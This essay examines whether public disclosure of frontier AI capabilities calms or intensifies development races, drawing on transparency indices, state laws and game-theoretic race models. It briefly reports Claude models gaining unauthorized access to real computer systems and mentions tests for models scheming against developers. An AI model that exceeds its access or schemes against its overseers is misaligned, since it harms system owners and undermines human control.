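# Whether public disclosure of frontier AI capabilities dampens or intensifies races

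## What do AI developers disclose, and what would it mean for a race to intensify?

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Observers often describe their competition as a race, in which each side gains by being ahead and may sacrifice safety to get ahead. Disclosure means sharing information about an AI system or its development with people outside the developer. Developers long chose what to disclose, but since 2025 several governments have begun to require disclosure. At least one developer has supported such requirements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) for laws requiring the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and test results.

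People who worry about the AI race disagree about how disclosure affects it. Some expect it to calm the race. A developer that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities has to guess how close they are, and a wrong guess can make it hurry unnecessarily. Accurate information would prevent that mistake and let developers who want to slow down check that others are slowing too.

Others expect disclosure to intensify races. News of a breakthrough gives competitors a target and their investors a reason to fund the effort, while published methods help imitators catch up faster. Some of the disclosed know-how is also dangerous regardless of who is ahead.

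The disagreement is hard to settle as stated because "disclosure" and "intensify" can each mean different things. Disclosure can mean publishing a safety policy or publishing training code, and a race can speed up without anyone skipping a safety test.

### Kinds of disclosure

The least a developer can reveal is that something is possible. For example, Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. From that sentence alone, a reader learns that current models can do this, but not how to build such a model.

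A developer reveals more when it publishes how capable a system is, usually as test scores. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades and compares AI companies, credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme against their developers. Competitors would clearly want to know the scores for AI research.

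Computing power and spending are the inputs to the race, but few companies give figures for them. IBM is an exception. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's estimate that its small model Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run.

Training methods pose the most obvious information hazard, a risk from spreading true information, because they explain how to build a model. Of the 13 companies in the same study, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train and run its model.

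Plans and commitments concern the future, so outsiders can check them only as time passes. For example, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic's published safety framework includes commitments to third-party audits.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. A system card, the document in which a developer summarises its tests of a new model, goes to everyone, including rivals. Disclosure specifically to a rival is less common, but in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI let each other run safety tests on their models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results afterwards. Governments receive some material in confidence, such as the risk summaries that California now requires. A bound inspector is an outsider who sees private material and must keep it private. After its three incidents, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that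 evaluates AI models. An embedded evaluator has the closest access of this kind, working inside a developer much as an employee would. A confidential report cannot alarm a competitor, and it can reassure one only if the recipient passes on a summary that the competitor believes.

Disclosure differs from release, which means making the AI system itself available for use. The enacted text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines deploying a model as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, similarly distinguishes open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can obtain, from transparent companies, which disclose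 their practices. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but score only 32 and 26 out of 100 for transparency, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

Releasing a model still discloses information about it, because anyone with access can measure what it does. Researchers have even recovered parts of a commercial model's internal structure by querying it.

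### What developers publish today

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what developers disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

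The fall in the average overstates the change in behaviour. The researchers made the criteria stricter between the two editions, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine carried over unchanged. Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves. But some companies did disclose less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024, 6 × 10²³ operations, but withheld the figure a year later. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 late enough that British lawmakers raised questions, as Stanford HAI recounts.

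The pattern of disclosure across subjects matters more for the race than the total scores do. The table gives the percentage of indicators that six prominent developers satisfied in Wan and colleagues' scoring.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 25 | 8 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 17 |
| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 44 |
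| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Capabilities | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Safety measures | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly open about risks and safety measures but disclose nothing meaningful about computing power. Wan and colleagues find that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders estimate used the most compute, and suggest that companies see their hardware as a competitive advantage. The low scores on capabilities have a different explanation. Twelve of the 13 companies publish test results, which also serve as advertising, but they leave out information that outsiders need to check them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.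 A rival can therefore see a claimed score but cannot tell how much to trust it or how much the result cost.

These scores describe models from the first half of 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all since published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

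### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text on GovBuddy, these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

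California requires developers to publish information about a model only when they deploy it. While a model is used only inside the company, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so a rival may learn nothing official about a competitor's strongest system until customers can use it.

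New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended bill from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to register and, if privately held, to name everyone who owns 5% or more. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration has opened, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

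Illinois has enacted a law of the same type, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed the states' efforts.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets developers' disclosure duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to meet them. More of the information goes to the regulator than to the public. Signatories give the EU's AI Office documentation of their models on request, including the computing power used in training, and those with the most capable models also send it a safety report on each of those models. The public gets a summary of the training data.

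Securities law requires companies listed in the United States to report their capital spending and material risks to investors. Anyone can therefore see how much a firm like Microsoft or Alphabet spends in total on buildings and equipment, but not the cost of a particular model. A private company has no such duty until it registers to sell shares to the public. None of these rules, American or European, requires a developer to publish its training code.

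### Four meanings of "intensify"

Someone who says that a disclosure intensified the race may mean that capabilities now advance faster, that developers spend more money and use more computing power, or that more developers have joined. Or they may mean that developers give up more safety by skipping tests, postponing security work or moving researchers away from safety research.

The four don't always change together. A company that hires more engineers to release three months sooner increases both its speed and its spending, but may test its model exactly as before. A newcomer who sees IBM's cost figures might decide to build a small model, which would add an entrant without speeding up anyone at the frontier. Some people also see more competition as a benefit. The California legislature wrote into SB 53 that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", though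 others may fear the added competition as a more crowded race.

A dispute over Claude 3 shows the problem with conflating these meanings. When Anthropic released the model in March 2024, some people concerned with AI safety objected on online forums that the release would worsen race dynamics, a phrase that covered at least two different fears.

One concern was that OpenAI would respond to Claude 3 by cutting corners. To release its next model three months early, it would have to take time from the main training run, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, the tests for dangerous behaviour, or product development. A model meant to beat Claude 3 could hardly do with less training, so OpenAI would most likely shorten the safety tests and the trials with users. Shorter user trials would mostly make the product worse, but the critics were concerned about shorter safety tests, which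 might become a habit that lasted until a model was dangerous enough for the tests to matter. OpenAI could also shift resources from safety to building stronger models. Its existing safety researchers could not easily switch to that work, so the greater risk was that it would assign new staff and processors there instead of to safety.

The other fear was that OpenAI would learn something from Claude 3. This can happen even when a developer publishes no methods. When OpenAI offered a model that could insert text into the middle of a document, an outside observer worked out from that fact alone how the company might have rearranged its training data. Learning of this kind helps a rival advance but gives it no reason to test less, and a release can frighten a competitor into skipping tests even if the competitor learns nothing from it.

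One effect can still lead to the other. A rival that catches up shrinks the leader's margin, and a leader with a smaller margin may decide that it can no longer be careful and stay ahead. But this claim about how leaders behave needs its own evidence.

Defenders of the release thought Claude 3 was too little ahead of OpenAI's existing model to provoke a drastic response. They also argued that Anthropic's position near the frontier had encouraged competitors to adopt their own safety policies. One reply was that these policies might not work and would give false comfort. Nobody outside OpenAI could see its plans, so people on both sides were guessing what it would do.

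### Nash equilibrium

How much testing a developer cuts depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and their decisions depend on what they expect it to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interdependent choices. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two developers can each be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets 3 points; if both are hasty, each gets 2. If only one is hasty, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. Each developer therefore gets more points by being hasty, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty, even though both would prefer the 3 points. If they face this choice only once, seeing the other's choice would not help either of them.

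The outcome can change if the reward for joint care rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because both developers have come to fear an accident. A developer that expects its rival to be careful then does best to be careful too (5 against 4), while one that expects haste does best to be hasty (2 against 1). This gives two equilibria, joint care and joint haste, and which one the developers reach depends on what each believes about the other. A disclosure that the rival believes could move them from joint haste to joint care.

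Models of races often also assume that each developer knows only its own capability. Each developer then chooses a rule for how much safety to give up at each level of capability, such as giving up more the weaker its system is. In equilibrium, no developer would want to change its rule if the others kept theirs.

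## Do racers take more risk when they know each other's capabilities?

The best-known answer comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI and found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Some later work repeats the finding in that general form. For example, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the model with showing that "knowing too much about a rival's progress" makes a catastrophe more likely.

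The formulas support only the claim that letting rivals see each other's capabilities can be safer or more dangerous, depending on how much they mind losing and how much they can gain by cutting corners. In this model, a race intensifies only in that the winner gives up more safety, since no one spends more money or joins late.

### A race that the highest score wins

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

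A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival succeeds first. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, one point seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by abandoning all precautions while the strongest keeps them.

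Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the cut gains it εes/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is therefore

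1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

With private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the gain from a small cut against the added risk now gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. That rate matters because if stronger teams are also safer, the teams' scores lie close together, and a small cut overtakes more of them. The solution is s = x/K, again up to 1, where K = e(n − 1) + 1. Weak teams are reckless, strong ones are careful, and the strongest always wins. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives a chance of disaster of

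1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team wins again, but its safety now depends on Δ, its lead over the second-strongest. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that, up to 1. The chance of disaster is

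1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, K is 2, so the private risk is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3 and the public risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. In the last row, K is 1.5, so the private risk is 1 − 1/4.5 = 7/9 and the public risk is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 2/3.

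The general claim sounds strong because complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues defend this case as realistic for its time, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. But disclosure can't create or remove that kind of ignorance, because a developer learns what its models can do by testing them, whether or not it tells anyone. Taken literally, the jump from 0% to 33% in the first row implies that developers shouldn't test their own models. That would be a strange lesson, because tests also find dangers, which the race model leaves out.

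When a developer discloses its capabilities, it changes what its rivals know and moves the race from private towards public information. The general claim is false for that step, because disclosure raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row but lowers it from 78% to 67% in the last.

### Why the ranking reverses

With private information, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, and since the strongest team wins, this requires every team to be weak. As μ grows, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, two capable teams that would each have been careful find out that they are level and drop their precautions to get ahead, so a disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they both are. That chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ, which is why the public risk is about seven times the private risk when μ is 10.

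When μ is small, private information creates a worse problem, because even a team with a large lead cuts safety in case a rival is right behind it. In the last row of the table, the strongest possible team, with a capability of 0.5, chooses a safety level of only a third. If it could see that its lead was 0.4, it would choose 0.8.

Enmity affects safety more under public information than under private information. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a given lead supports under public information, but raises safety by only a third under private information with two teams. As enmity approaches zero, with μ still at 0.5, the risk disappears under public information but stays near 67% under private information. The teams hardly care who wins by then, but under private information each still worries that if it takes more care, a weaker and more reckless team will finish first.

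At maximum enmity, by contrast, secrecy is never riskier than disclosure. With two teams and e = 1, the private and public risks are identical until μ reaches 1, and beyond that the public risk is always higher. At e = 0.5, both risks are 27% when μ is about 1.67.

So the model does not support a general rule for or against disclosure. In the body of the report, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are low and to guard it otherwise, and they add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), they make their policy conclusions conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

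The effect of adding teams depends on whether capabilities are public. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are more likely to be close. It lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3% when capabilities are private, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong. In this model, a disclosure that attracts new entrants as well as informing existing rivals would therefore raise the risk in two ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more pessimistic result about entrants using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In that model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

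### When the leader can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly ahead may still come second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but turn the race into a lottery that favours the better performer. Two states compete, and one that leads by d in performance (capability minus safety) wins with probability

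1/(1 + exp(−md)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, the outcome is a coin toss regardless of performance. A racer with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6, 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Decisiveness tends to be low when a technology is new and nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology builds on an existing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a country couldn't tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and effort had become a much surer way to win.

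In this model, making capabilities public has two opposite effects on risk-taking. The wide-gap effect reduces it when the states discover that one is far ahead. The laggard then has little prospect of winning however much safety it gives up, and the leader can be careful without much fear of losing. If capabilities had stayed private, the laggard might have cut corners in the hope that its rival was weak too, and the leader might have cut them for fear that its rival was strong. The close-race effect increases risk-taking when the states discover that they are nearly level, because each can hope to win by giving up a little more safety than the other.

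Which effect is larger depends largely on decisiveness (m), because it determines how much two equally capable states can gain by cutting safety. If they know they are equal, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4. That gain is worth εmes/4, where e is enmity and s is the safety level, while the cut adds ε/2 in risk because the state wins half the time. The gain and the added risk are equal when s = 2/(me). With enmity at 0.9, both states take full precautions if luck matters enough to keep m below about 2.2. They keep 37% of full safety at m = 6 and 22% at m = 10, and the share approaches zero as m grows.

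Under private information, behaviour changes much more slowly as decisiveness falls, because most of the risk comes from states that know they are weak, and these states become only a little more careful when luck matters somewhat more. Risk therefore falls faster under public information, which eventually becomes the safer of the two. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is riskier below m = 6 and public information is riskier above it.

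They call the region above the switch one of high decisiveness. At m = 6, a state facing an equally capable and fully careful rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 99.8% by abandoning all its precautions, and to 65% by giving up a tenth of its safety. Few people would claim to know whether skipping a tenth of a frontier developer's safety work would shift its odds that much. If it would shift them less, openness is the better policy in the model.

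High decisiveness alone isn't enough to make secrecy safer. For the limit of perfect decisiveness, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put both the private and the public risk at about 49% at the values in the plotted example. In that limit, publicity is more dangerous than secrecy if the range of capabilities (μ) is wider than in the example, and less dangerous if it is narrower. The published abstract omits this dependence on μ and states that public information is less risky "except under high decisiveness".

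Emery-Xu and colleagues also question whether only the winner's precautions matter. A losing state may run dangerous tests of its own, which would make the wide-gap effect look less reassuring. In the limit of perfect decisiveness, a laggard with enmity at 0.9 takes only a tenth of the precautions the leader takes, even when the gap is wide. This is harmless if the laggard's technology never operates, but it could be very harmful if a failed test can cause the disaster.

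In this version of the model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Risk rises with the loser's weight, whatever the states know about each other, because each state's precautions reduce only its own performance while the benefit is shared, as with cuts to carbon emissions. When the winner and loser count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose 45% less safety than they would if only the winner counted. Fairly capable states become the most dangerous, because they are likely to win and no longer bear the full consequences of their own carelessness.

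### What the models leave out

In both models, learning about a rival never makes a racer more capable. That assumption is reasonable when a racer discloses a test score, but not when it discloses a training method. Suppose enmity is 1 and a leader is 0.6 ahead, so that under perfect decisiveness it keeps 60% of full safety. If it publishes a technique that reveals its lead but also lets the laggard close half the gap, its lead falls to 0.3 and its safety falls to 30%. The models' case for openness therefore applies to disclosures that show rivals how capable a racer is but teach them little else.

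The models also leave out the mistaken beliefs about rivals that disclosure is supposed to correct. Racers in the private-information case don't know a rival's capability, but they know the range of possible values and how likely each one is, so their estimates are right on average. If real developers tend to overestimate each other, the models understate how much accurate information would help. If developers tend to underestimate each other, the models understate the shock of learning that rivals are more capable than expected.

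The model also assumes that racers don't choose what to reveal. Their capabilities are either secret or public, and when they are public everyone believes them. In practice, a leader might announce wide leads and keep quiet about narrow ones, but rivals would soon learn to take its silence as a sign that the race was close. Information also goes out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by letting rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them.

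Another gap is that both models assume a disaster is at most as bad as losing to a hated rival, and that it hurts every racer equally. Roussel and colleagues allow the loss of control over a superintelligent AI to be far worse than losing the race. The two states in their model know roughly how far apart they are, and each decides whether to pause or to race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level, which agrees with the close-race effect. But if both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each prefers to pause even if the other does not. If they consider it somewhat less bad, a joint pause is stable as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. This suggests that information about how dangerous a system is may affect races differently from information about how capable it is, although a single test result often contains both.

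The most basic simplification is that everyone chooses once, so a laggard can't respond to the leader's next move. Studying whether laggards give up or speed up during a race requires a model that unfolds over time. However, an experiment with repeated choices gives some reason to doubt the wide-gap effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who had played an AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned them more immediately, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

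Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players who were ahead chose it less. This pattern is fragile, and it came from an exploratory analysis after neither planned hypothesis held up. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice. The experiment's design also limits what it can show about disclosure. Every player could follow the race, so there was no comparison with a race in which progress was hidden. A player could gain at most half a step per round on an opponent, so few fell hopelessly behind. Still, the results don't support the idea that people become more careful when they see they are losing.

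In the same experiment, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had made one in the previous round, which is information that neither formal model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han's players were reacting to what their opponent did as well as to how far ahead the opponent was. Anthropic and OpenAI reveal much more about their safety measures than about their computing power, so each may find the other's conduct easiest to observe, and evidence that a competitor is careful could matter more than evidence that it is weak.

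### How decisive is a lead in AI?

Much may depend on decisiveness, but nobody has measured it for AI. The closest evidence is about how long leads last.

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median one held it for about seven weeks. Some of them overtook the previous leader by less than the index's margin of error. Epoch AI also counts each lead from the model's release date, so the figures don't show which laboratory had the most capable unreleased model.

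Gaps between groups of developers are longer but still short. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimated that the best models with openly available weights trailed the best closed ones by four months in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

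These figures mainly show that the race is close. Leaders keep losing their lead, but that doesn't establish that a lead in AI isn't decisive, which depends on how much a small lead would be worth at the end of the race. In the models, a close race can be the safest kind or the most dangerous kind depending on that value. Short leads also limit how careful a leader can be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

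Commercial results are more direct evidence about decisiveness, and they suggest that it has been low so far. OpenAI's lead of nearly a year with GPT-4 did not secure the market. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that its revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's has been growing tenfold. The industry's behaviour a few years ago also suggested low decisiveness. In a summary of their work for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that leading laboratories published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety. The three researchers thought the earlier model predicted otherwise, and they attributed the difference to uncertainty about the path ahead. Low enmity between the laboratories would explain it equally well.

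However, people who fear the race think the prize is military or political dominance, not market share. They expect a much more capable system to bring that dominance, and nobody has yet won or lost that race. Roussel and colleagues note that other researchers dispute whether winning it would bring a decisive advantage. That dispute is partly about enmity in the models' sense, because a rival's success does little harm if its advantage is small or fades quickly, even if the rival is hostile.

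Decisiveness has probably risen since Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, judging by their rough guide. They expect it to be high when racers are confident that progress will be fast and when each product improves on the last. In 2023 they treated talk of imminent human-level AI as hype and cited surveyed experts who thought such progress was decades away. Leading developers no longer plan on that basis. Anthropic (2026) hopes that democracies will have a commanding lead by 2028, to avoid what it calls a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with the Chinese Communist Party. Its concern is the close-race effect, in a rivalry with high enmity and a date two years away. The company prefers to widen the gap through measures such as export controls.

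What racers believe about decisiveness matters as much as its true value, because they choose their precautions before they know how the race will end. A state that thinks the outcome is mostly luck may still cut corners if it thinks its rival believes otherwise, a possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for future work. Disclosure can therefore also affect the race by changing these beliefs. A developer that shows its capabilities rising steadily with computing power reveals both how far ahead it is and that effort reliably brings results. Learning the size of the gap might calm a rival that is far behind, but evidence that effort brings results makes every racer see the race as more decisive.

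## Do laggards give up or speed up when they see the leader?

Economists have studied this question since the 1980s using models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish wins the prize. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, but the firms in most patent-race models can watch a rival and change their minds. A laggard that gives up lowers total spending and leaves one fewer racer, while one that speeds up raises both spending and pace. The patent models don't cover safety, so whether a laggard also skips tests needs separate evidence.

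### When a tiny lead ends the race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that one firm's tiny lead can make the other quit. In their simplest model, two firms do research at the same fixed pace, but one starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery on any given day rises with its experience, and each firm always knows how long the other has been at work. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but both would expect a loss if they carried on until one succeeded.

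The follower could still win by luck, and its chances may be almost as good as the leader's. It quits anyway, for reasons that work backwards from a later point in the race:

1. Both firms work at the same pace, so the leader always has more experience.
2. At some point the leader has enough experience to break even, even against a rival that never stops. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit.
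3. The leader can foresee this, so it has no reason to quit earlier.
4. The follower can foresee it too. If it stays, it will pay for research during the least productive phase and then quit, so it quits immediately.

Economists call it preemption when a follower drops out of a race because it sees that the leader is ahead. This happens only if the follower can't commit to staying in. If it could, the leader might drop out instead.

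Preemption also requires that the follower can't overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues relax this assumption by splitting the research into two stages, with a preliminary invention in between. A lucky follower can make the preliminary invention first and take the lead, and the former leader may then quit. In this model, the follower either quits at the start, tries for a limited time or keeps going, depending on the costs and the prize.

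### When news arrives late

A monitoring lag, the delay before firms learn what a rival has done, can also sustain competition. Suppose the prize is worth 110. In each period, a firm can quit, walk one step for 10 or sprint two steps for 25. Sprinting costs more per step, so a firm with no rival would walk. Each firm sees the other's position only when the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

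If the firms are level with one step left, both sprint. Each pays 25 for an even chance of winning 110, so its expected profit is 30.

Now suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader walks, the follower can sprint and tie, which is worth 55 and costs 25. If the leader sprints too, the follower loses the 25 it spent. If the follower always quit, the leader would walk, and the follower would then gain by sprinting. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader walks 45% of the time and the follower quits 73% of the time, and each sprints otherwise.

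A follower that is two steps behind always quits. Even if it moves fast while the leader moves slowly, it will still be one step behind, and a firm one step behind makes no profit on average. Once the follower quits, the leader slows down.

If the firms could see each other twice as often, each could make only half as much progress unseen, and a follower would compete only if it was at most half a step behind. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks towards zero, a follower quits as soon as it sees any lead. This is the most favourable case for disclosure, because the leader can slow down once its competitor has quit.

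Higher stakes counteract this. When the prize is 110, firms that are level both sprint only over the last four steps, but when the prize is doubled, they both sprint over the last eight.

A delay in a firm's own results has a different effect from a delay in news about its rivals. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which everyone sees each investment immediately but has to wait for its outcome. If the wait is long enough, investors sometimes pause because they fear that an earlier investor's success is already on its way.

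### Do followers slacken or work harder?

Most real competitors can reduce their effort without leaving the race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. When they added luck to the research, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the follower stayed in the race but made less effort than the leader, and efforts rose as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a race with two stages. When a follower reduces its effort because it is behind, this is called the discouragement effect. In these models, a race calms when competitors learn that the gap is wide and intensifies when they learn that it is narrow, as with the close-race effect on safety.

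Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached the opposite result by letting past research keep contributing to a firm's chance of success. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then ease off, because it may make the discovery anyway, while a follower with little knowledge has to rely on new work. When each unit of knowledge adds equally to the chance of success, the follower always spends more than the leader. In one example where the leader starts with a large stock and the follower with none, the follower would win 14% of races that ended almost immediately, but it catches up enough to win 28% overall.

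The result is weaker when each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. The follower may then put in less effort at first and try to catch up only after it has built up some knowledge of its own.

The disagreement arises partly because staying in the race costs different amounts in the two models. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the follower must pay for a full research programme or leave, whereas firms in Doraszelski's model can do a little research very cheaply, so they never have to quit.

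The limited evidence from real industries suggests that laggards speed up. Doraszelski cites studies of disk drives and high-end computers in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder to catch up. Leaders can also react to a challenger. When Celera Genomics announced in 1998 that it would try to sequence the human genome first, the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which was ahead at the time, responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and speeding up its work.

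A laboratory test also gave the discouragement effect little support. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play Harris and Vickers's race. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

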